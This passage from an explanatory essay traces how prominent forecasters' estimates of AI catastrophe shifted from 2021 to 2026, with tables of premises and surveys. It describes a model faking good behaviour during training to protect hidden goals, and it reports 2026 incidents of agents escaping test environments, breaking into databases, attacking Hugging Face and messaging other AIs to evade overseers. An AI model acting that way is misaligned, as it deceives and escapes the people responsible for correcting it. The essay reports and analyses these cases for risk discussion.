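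A low conditional estimate can also be mistaken for a fall in someone's overall estimate. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. The 7% is not his estimate of the risk under current conditions.

### Whether good behaviour will carry over

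Hubinger is pleased with current models but still expects trouble. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he calls most of them "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between a future shaped by the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and one shaped by those of a typical human, he would probably pick Claude's.

In early 2024 he had given separate probabilities to three ways training might make a model's goals go catastrophically wrong. Learning to predict text might produce a misaligned agent by itself (5–10%). Reinforcement learning might bring out a harmful character among the many a model can imitate (10–15%). Training on long tasks in the real world might create an agent with its own lasting goals (20–25%). He has published a new figure only for the first, now 1–5%. Adding the three ranges, which ignores any overlap,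 gives 35–50% before the change and 31–45% after. Even the drop in the first estimate did not surprise him much, because he and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that a system trained only to predict would remain a predictor.

His greatest worry is still the third route:

1. Companies will train AI on tasks such as running a business for years, because there is money in it. Wealth, influence and staying in operation help with almost any such task, so the training rewards a model for seeking them.
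2. Enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. If those goals differ from what the developers want, the agent has a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes them.
4. Once it does this, its results look good, and further training no longer corrects its goals.

Belrose had argued that training would remove a secret plan because the plan does nothing to improve the model's ratings. In Hubinger's scenario, the hidden goal does improve them, because it is the reason the model behaves well. Hubinger thought the good record of existing models was weak evidence about this kind of training, since developers had done little of it by November 2025. Garriga-Alonso disagreed that the hard part was still untested. He replied that pessimists before 2020 had expected artificial intelligence to look like ruthless optimisation, but what developers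 built looks more like a multitude of people.

Leike shares some of Hubinger's caution. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read what models do and judge whether it is acceptable. With a system far more capable than they are, they would be trying to raise a score on a test they could not see or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising work that is hard to judge, and made little progress.

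Leike's plan is to build an AI as good as people at alignment research, check its work while people still understand it, and let it solve the harder problem. One reader objected that this removes a safeguard of ordinary science, in which human research groups make different mistakes and catch each other's. Many copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI also thought that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he judged the improvement too small to match the rising stakes. For example, if a new model makes serious errors half as often but people give it ten times as many important tasks, serious errors rise fivefold. One critic questioned whether alignment had improved, arguing that companies keep training away the misbehaviour they can see, so their models will come to look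 aligned whether or not they are.

### An estimate that rose in 2026

In 2026 AI agents began misbehaving on real computer systems as well as in staged tests. They broke out of the restricted environments where developers ran them, got into other organisations' databases and sent other AI systems messages meant to escape human overseers' notice. Bengio had been hopeful in January, but by September he was warning that humanity was losing control.

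One blogger with a low estimate did publish a much higher one. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports a rise from 3.38% in about a year. Most of it came from a change of method. Robins builds his own estimate from a chain of separate judgements, and this rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 he had then cut the result more than tenfold, partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. He now considers that naive. In 2026 he allowed only for the opinion of superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and gave it a weight of 60%:

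0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%.

If he had applied the same formula to his old 37.5%, he would have got about 15.5%, so the new method accounts for roughly 12 of the 14 points. Robins also gives the superforecasters' 2026 median for 2100 as 2.4%, close to the 2.13% from the 2022 tournament.

The steerability argument had not persuaded Robins either. In both years he gave only a 20% chance that aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem. He lowered his estimate of the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, because the agents had done things that they themselves admitted were wrong. But he raised his estimate of the chance that people would spot and stop a rogue AI in time from 20% to 30%, because the agents' misconduct had come before any catastrophe and both companies and governments had reacted.

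## Shorter AGI timelines and higher estimates

In 2023 and 2024, and again in 2026, many forecasters began to expect AGI sooner. If AGI arrives earlier, more of the danger falls within any fixed period, such as the years to 2070, and people may have less time to prepare. Both effects should raise estimates of catastrophe, but few published estimates have clearly risen for either reason.

### What an earlier date does to an estimate

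To estimate the risk up to 2070, a forecaster can take each year in turn, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that year by the risk if it arrives then, and add up the results:

P(catastrophe by 2070) = the sum, over every year to 2070, of P(AGI arrives that year) × P(catastrophe, given AGI that year).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2045 and a 40% chance of arriving between 2045 and 2070. After some impressive new models come out, the forecaster raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to 30%. How much the forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe rises depends on whether they think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI.

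| Risk if AGI arrives | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, whenever it comes | 12% | 18% |
| 30% before 2045, 15% from 2045 to 2070 | 12% | 22.5% |

In the top row, the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to come before 2070 but no more dangerous than before. This deadline effect raises the estimate by 6 points. In the bottom row, the forecaster also thinks people will handle AGI worse if it comes early, and this preparation effect adds another 4.5 points.

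The deadline effect is limited because the chance that AGI arrives by the deadline can't exceed 100%. Ord's 10% estimate for the next century assumed roughly an even chance of AGI in that time, so it would rise to about 20% if AGI were certain. A higher estimate would require a more pessimistic view of what happens once AGI exists. The deadline effect doesn't apply to estimates that already assume AGI will be built.

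The effect of having less time to prepare is harder to estimate, since it depends on whether extra years help. Carlsmith thought they would help somewhat. In judging how hard it would be to control the objectives of advanced AI, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. He also hoped for early "warning shots", cases where a fairly weak system lies to people or breaks out of a test environment and developers catch it. The earlier these come, the more time researchers and governments have to respond.

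The value of warning shots, though, depends on how long they come before the first really dangerous systems. That gap could be long even if AGI comes soon, or short if AGI comes late and then improves very fast. People can also waste the time they have. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, yet the problem is still growing. He also expects an AI system to find automated factories, drones and weapons easier to take over than ones that need human workers. There will presumably be more of the automated kind in 2060 than in 2030, so late AGI could be more dangerous in some respects.

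### Carlsmith's six premises

The arrival date of advanced AI made little difference to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans. This is a less demanding standard than AGI. His argument for catastrophe by 2070 has six premises, each of which assumes the previous ones are true. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises.

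| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
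| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of the six:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

Only the first premise is about when the technology arrives. If it were certain, the product would rise to 7.9%, an increase of less than three points. Smaller changes to other premises can raise the product more. Adding ten points to each of the third, fourth and fifth premises, while keeping the first at 65%, gives 9.3%.

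A shortage of time would also raise the risk through those three premises. Carlsmith set the third at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed a system. A system could pass by pretending to behave well, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would watch for. He doubted the fourth mainly because people would have seen quite a few warning shots by then and nobody wants to cause a trillion-dollar accident. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. Less time would make testing and warnings less reassuring, but Carlsmith did not say by how much.

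He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. The total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

### Why 5% became more than 10%

By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Raising the probability that advanced AI systems arrive from 65% to 100% would have brought his estimate to only 7.9%, so he must have changed the probability of at least one other premise or put much more weight on disasters outside the argument. If he kept the probability of arrival at 65%, his estimate of the risk once such systems exist must have risen from about 8% to more than 15%.

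He explained the change a year later in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), having given no reason in the note he added to his report. He writes that he came to think the 5% was too low fairly soon after publishing it. It implied that once machines could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be fine. When he imagined being in that situation, he expected to be "very scared. More than 8% scared," so he raised his estimate.

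This reason came from Carlsmith noticing that two of his own beliefs conflicted, not from shorter timelines or a new AI system. He says he may also have received some worrying evidence between the two estimates, but his other explanation is "whatever, I was just wrong". His estimate had more than doubled in about a year, although by the rules of probability someone at 5% should think it less than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double.

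Carlsmith considers an objection to raising his estimate now because he expects to be more afraid later. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane takes off, but shouldn't raise their estimate today because of it. Carlsmith calls the matter a judgement call, but sides with his future self because that self will have seen much more of the technology. He would also become less worried if he met advanced AI and found it less frightening than expected, and the argument would be weak if it counted only fear.

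*Shorter version of report on existential risk* repeats Carlsmith's "greater than 10%", now as the chance that humanity is permanently disempowered within his lifetime. He calls the arrival of powerful AI agents in that period "more likely than not", which is consistent with his earlier 65%, so the wording is no evidence that he raised his estimate because he expected such agents sooner.

### When growing worry is reasonable

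A rational forecaster can sometimes predict the likely direction of their next revision, though people sometimes say otherwise. Carlsmith shows this with an example he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. There is therefore an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and lower it to zero.

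You should expect to become more worried, because 80% of the time you will pass the place without seeing a sign and your estimate will rise to 10%. The other 20% of the time it will fall to zero. A likely rise of two points balances an unlikely fall of eight:

80% × 2 = 20% × 8.

This is another example of the deadline effect. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but not certain, and probably safe, should expect to worry a bit more each year that progress continues, and less if AGI arrives and does no harm.

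Shorter timelines can raise a person's estimate of catastrophe only as far as the risk they already thought AGI would pose if it arrived. If their estimate rises further, they must also have changed their mind about how dangerous AGI would be. Similarly, someone who always expected rapid progress, but became several times more worried when ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out, can't explain the increase by progress they already expected.

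Carlsmith suspects that many such increases come from a failure of imagination. Suppose you are 80% sure that a future model, say GPT-6, will be "scary smart", and that you would put doom at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. Your estimate today should be 42%. But the model is years away and feels unreal, so you guess you would put doom at only 20% if it were scary smart, which brings today's estimate to 18%. When the model comes out, your estimate rises to 50%, although the model is no more capable than you predicted.

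Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new models in 2023. If others react in the same way, their estimates of catastrophe can rise simply because AGI feels closer, even if they haven't changed their predicted dates or their view of how well prepared people are. Carlsmith notes that the opposite also happens, and people are sometimes unmoved by an achievement they once expected to find frightening, because it arrives while the rest of life is still ordinary.

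### The reviewers' dates and estimates

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The last column below shows each reviewer's implied risk if the systems become feasible by 2070, which is their overall estimate divided by their probability of that happening.

| Reviewer | Such systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe, if feasible |
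|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Over 77% | Over 90% |
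| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

The reviewers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive are a poor guide to their estimates of catastrophe. Lifland and Nanda gave the same arrival forecast as Carlsmith, but Lifland's estimate of catastrophe was six times Carlsmith's. Levinstein and Thorstad agreed with each other on arrival, but their catastrophe estimates differed by a factor of 600,000. The anonymous computer scientist was almost certain that advanced AI would arrive and thought catastrophe very unlikely, though this reviewer may have misread one of the premises.

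Wallace and the software engineer gave the same overall estimate, 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that the systems would arrive by 2070 but thought they would be fairly dangerous if they did. The engineer expected them to arrive, but also expected warning shots and corrections to prevent serious failures. If both became certain that the systems would arrive by 2070, Wallace's estimate would rise about tenfold and the engineer's would hardly change. Predicting how someone will react to faster AI progress therefore requires both their probability that the systems will arrive and their probability of catastrophe if they do, but most public lists of p(doom) give only one number.

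The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, including the one about advanced AI arriving, but still put the overall risk at 1% because they thought misbehaving systems were very unlikely to disempower humanity. On a separate question, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward their estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he had already accounted for thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

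Shah tried the exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, or about 4% after raising the probability of one premise he thought he had underestimated. He attributed the small difference from Carlsmith's 5% to his greater optimism about possible remedies. Shah had given 9% in 2020, but that figure had no 2070 deadline and was not limited to one argument, so he had not necessarily become less worried.

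Some of the more pessimistic reviewers objected to the method. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can push an estimate down if people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, or forget to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. Kokotajlo's answers for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares thought the argument should be framed around survival, which requires many things to go right. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and two versions framed around survival, and got a risk of about 5% each time. He didn't consider this much of a check, because he had worked with the original six premises for so long.

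### What the group surveys can test

Shorter timelines could raise risk estimates by making AGI more likely to arrive before a given deadline, or by leaving less time to prepare for it. Grace's surveys of AI researchers can test only the second effect, because their risk question assumed that high-level machine intelligence exists and set no deadline. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, while the median risk estimate stayed the same and the mean fell. If researchers thought that losing thirteen years of preparation made disaster much more likely, the mean should have risen, unless something else reassured them at the same time.

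The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel found a much stronger link in 2026. Its experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Because the same experts considered both cases, the fivefold difference can't come from optimists and pessimists having different timelines. But a change in timelines need not change anyone's overall estimate fivefold. If an expert held exactly these two figures and treated rapid and slow progress as the only possibilities, even a big increase in the chance of rapid progress, from 20% to 50%, would raise their overall estimate only from 3.6% to 6%.

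The panel's views on AI progress did shift during the previous year. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The changes below come from members who answered both times.

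| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 42.0% |

These revisions are real but mostly small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. The superforecasters raised their forecasts the most and were also the most likely to expect a good outcome, while the public barely changed its forecasts and was the least hopeful. The last column comes from everyone surveyed in 2026 and covers AI's overall effect on one country, so it doesn't directly measure expectations of catastrophe. Still, a person can expect AI to matter much more without expecting it to go badly.

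In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because experts already put arrival this century at 80%, the deadline effect can add little to their 5% estimate of a catastrophe by 2100. Certainty that AGI will arrive by then would raise that estimate to only about 6%.

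The panel may have to raise its forecasts of near-term progress further. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

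### Dates and risk among AI safety leaders

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to nearly −0.5.

The Summit was also an unusually poor sample for detecting a strong link between timelines and risk estimates. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, every respondent's date for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2027 and 2045. The risk question ran to 2100, so nearly everyone already expected AGI well before the deadline. Any remaining link would come mostly from the preparation effect, though people who are impressed by AI may also give both early dates and high risks for that reason.

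The respondents' AGI timelines made a clearer difference to what they wanted to do. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. This could be because people with shorter timelines think takeover is the more likely disaster, or because they think work on it is more urgent, which they could believe without having a higher estimate.

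### People whose dates and estimates both have a history

Repeated forecasts by the same people can show changes of opinion more clearly than group averages, which can also shift when the group's members change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) collects such forecasts for this reason. It shows that these people moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Benjamin Todd was the only person in the collection who moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026, including the author, moved it earlier.

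This back-and-forth tests the link between timelines and risk estimates better than a steady trend would. If shorter timelines lead people to raise their estimates of catastrophe, the same people's estimates should have risen up to 2024, fallen slightly in 2025 and risen again in 2026. Few people have published enough risk figures to check this, and those with some published figures for both timelines and risk do not follow a single pattern.

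| Who | Expected date of AGI | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 20 to 50 years away, then 20 or less by March 2023 | No figure from before the change; 10–20% since 2024 |
| Carlsmith | Not among his reasons for the revision | 5% in 2021, over 10% by May 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | Later during 2025, sooner in 2026 | 65% by 2070 in his review of Carlsmith; 70% for "doom" in 2023 |
| The writer of *My AI vibes are shifting* | Further off by about 2025 | 5%, then 1% |

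Of the four, only the forum writer published a changed estimate and gave a changed AGI date as a reason. The writer lowered the estimate when AGI seemed further away, which is consistent with the two effects, but also had other reasons. Hinton came to expect AGI sooner, but he had not published an estimate before, so nobody can say how much the change in date raised his.

Kokotajlo would be the most useful person to follow because his dates have changed direction twice, but his 65% and 70% are too close together, and too differently defined, to count as a revision. He already expected AGI around 2030 when he gave the 65%, which left little room for the deadline effect to change his estimate. He and Lifland now work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and updates its forecasts several times a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines had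 become slightly shorter. The group's model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

Changing such a forecast by a year or two affects long-range risk less than headlines suggest. A commenter on the Summit survey points out that in January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. With a range that wide, a forecaster can move the median from 2030 to 2032 and barely change the probability that superintelligence arrives before 2070.

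## AI company leaders and staff, 2023 to 2026

Company leaders and researchers see new models before the public does, so their estimates might be the first to change if AI becomes more dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10–25% in 2023 and at 25% in 2025. Elon Musk's figure has stayed at around 20%. Neither man's estimate clearly changed as models became autonomous agents. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He had given a much higher p(doom) before, although the public treated the new estimate as news.

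### Amodei's 25%

At a Fortune conference in July 2023, a journalist asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic (2023) reports in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. Earlier in the session, he had sorted the dangers of AI into three groups. Bias and misinformation were already here. Within a couple of years, people might use models to do serious harm with science and biology. Later, models with "agency", which act in the world instead of only writing text, might become hard to stop, and he placed existential risk at the extreme end of this group. He did not say what going wrong would involve, so his 10–20% could cover all three groups or only the worst cases.

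Axios describes a slightly wider range, 10–25%, also from 2023, as Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". He discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe that October in an episode of The Logan Bartlett Show podcast, *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023).

At a Washington summit on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's answer did not mention extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his answer as meaning a "society-ending disaster", which some people could survive. A permanent dictatorship would surely also count as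 things going really, really badly. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on his estimate of the probability of extinction, which could be far lower.

He gave a 75% chance to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a mediocre future. He was probably simplifying the possibilities into two outcomes for a live audience.

These are the figures from company leaders. None of them has a deadline.

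| Who | When | What the number covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | AI "will go wrong" | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Later in 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
| Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | "Doom", with no definition | 0–10% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Musk | Reported in September 2025 | "Doom", with no definition | Up to 20% |
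| Musk | Reported in September 2026 | "Doom", with no definition | About 20% |

Amodei's figures could reflect a small rise. If his best guess in 2023 was the middle of his 10–25% range, it rose from 17.5% to 25% in two years. It is just as likely that he repeated the top of that range in 2025 because the interviewer wanted one number. Axios noted that year that he had given the 25% figure before.

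In those two years, AI companies began selling the kind of system he had warned about in 2023, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's own Claude Code. He had expected models to gain agency, so his 2023 estimate presumably allowed for it. He would have had reason to raise the estimate only if agents arrived sooner or behaved worse than he expected.

### Musk and the other chief executives

Press reports of Musk's estimate seldom include its date or the outcome he had in mind. In September 2025, Axios wrote that he had put his p(doom) "as high as 20%". A year later it gave "around 20%", while Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, listed him at 10–30%. The differences seem to reflect how each writer summarised his past remarks, and nothing in these reports suggests he had revised his view.

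In July 2025, after releasing the Grok 4 model, Elon Musk said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This describes how he felt about the risk, not how large he thought it was, so it isn't evidence that his estimate had changed.

Other chief executives have been less willing to give numbers. Google's Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios in early September 2026 that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Altman sounded worried, but nobody can tell how much his estimate changed without an earlier and a later figure.

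### Coxon's resignation

Altman made the remark shortly after investigators described how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A few days later Jakub Pachocki, the company's head of research, published his own concerns for humanity.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his central claim, that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He gave no probability for this. He also wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words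 for the press but expressed fear in private.

That night Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here", and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, but gave no figures to support this.

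Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). By Thursday afternoon his resignation post had more than 150 million views. He gave several interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. On Wednesday Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

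The political response began the same week, when Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Axios thought the larger political risk for the companies was that Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) suggests several reasons why this warning spread further than earlier ones. The Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI agents doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. Many people were already anxious about their jobs. A senior colleague had also agreed with Coxon within hours, when readers might have expected a denial.

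Some coverage changed the deadline of Hubinger's estimate. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, around 2030, but Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his figure as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. This shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the estimate sound more alarming.

Axios' explainer on p(doom) also printed a chart of a separate expert survey about "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030, in which dangerous AI capabilities scored 21.5%. A hurried reader could have mistaken that number for another estimate of the chance of extinction, because it is close to the article's figures for Musk and Hinton.

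### An old view with a new deadline

Hubinger had been pessimistic for years. In a forum discussion about pausing AI, probably in late 2023, he wrote that he tended to put "P(doom) around 80%" and thought he was "on the pessimistic side". He still opposed a global pause as unworkable and preferred that governments enforce responsible scaling policies, under which a company must have certain safeguards before it builds or releases more capable models. Hubinger had worked at MIRI and OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and he states on his forum profile that his posts there are his own views, not the company's.

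His later estimates were also well above 10%. After his November 2025 revision, his probabilities for three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong still added up to roughly 31–45%. In September 2026 he said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, which was consistent with these estimates.

Hubinger could have believed both estimates at once, so the drop from 80% to "more than 10%" doesn't show that he had become far less worried. The 80% was for doom, with no definition or deadline, while the "more than 10%" covers only the death of every human by 2036. The second estimate is also a lower bound, so it would be true if his real estimate were 11% or 40%.

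He seems to have published no earlier ten-year estimate, so his view of the next decade may have changed without leaving a record. In his post, he wrote that he agreed with Coxon and gave no hint that recent events or anything else had changed his mind. The size of the audience was clearly new, as was a deadline within most readers' lifetimes.

Buck Shlegeris, who works outside the AI companies, estimated a 35% chance of AI takeover over the same length of time, and called takeover the main reason he expected huge numbers of deaths in that period. People might survive a takeover, so his figure for extinction would be lower and could be close to Hubinger's.

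This shows that people whose employer is not about to sell shares also give estimates of this size. It does not confirm that Hubinger is right, because the two men belong to a small research community whose members read and discuss the same arguments, and neither has data on AI takeovers that the other lacks.

### Objections to the number

Many critics objected more to Hubinger's percentage than to his warning. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of alignment science at a leading company says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate. In the COVID debates, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and tested biological mechanisms, but nothing comparable exists for AI extinction. Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that he and Coxon each have less than a decade of professional experience.

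Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging many experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's.

Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives 10–20%, so these estimates do not come only from young programmers. But he calls his number a gut feeling, which supports the critics' main complaint about evidence.

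The lack of data is a problem for low estimates too. In *P(doom)*, a response to the week's events, the software developer Ronacher (2026) does not expect an extinction event and doubts that humanity would have much to worry about even if nobody slowed down. Like Hubinger's estimate, this is a judgement about an unprecedented event, and it has no more statistical support. Readers can assess Ronacher's reasons, such as that people can switch off today's misbehaving systems once they find them. They can also assess Hubinger's published reasons for expecting trouble, though his post on X did not include them.

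Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks, but wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a probability. This would avoid false precision, but it would also hide an important disagreement. Someone at 0.1% and someone at 50% could both say "AI could kill everyone", yet they would probably want very different policies. Gold allows that probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but a number meant for that use reached an audience of over 100 million. As Axios put it, a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to other people it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

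Harford also objects that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone make a decision. He describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfect and still useless, because the planners had not considered that laptops and game consoles might meet the demand. Similarly, a government told that the chance of extinction is 10% would still not know whether to worry most about engineered viruses, escaped agents or something else. Harford sees more use in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can observe whether such disasters happen and might learn from them about the larger risks.

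Other critics complained about Coxon's lack of detail. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and the journalist Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed nothing non-public about either company. Forlini agreed that the post named no project to stop, no law to pass and no leader who should resign.

Coxon's own account largely supports this. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He was judging where the industry was heading and offered no evidence of wrongdoing. Forlini still saw some value in the post, since a resignation without documents might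 make it easier for other employees to speak.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the agreement from current employees more shocking than the resignation. He recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If he remembers this correctly, it shows that people inside a laboratory can be badly wrong about timing, but a single case is little evidence of how often they are wrong.

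### Was it marketing?

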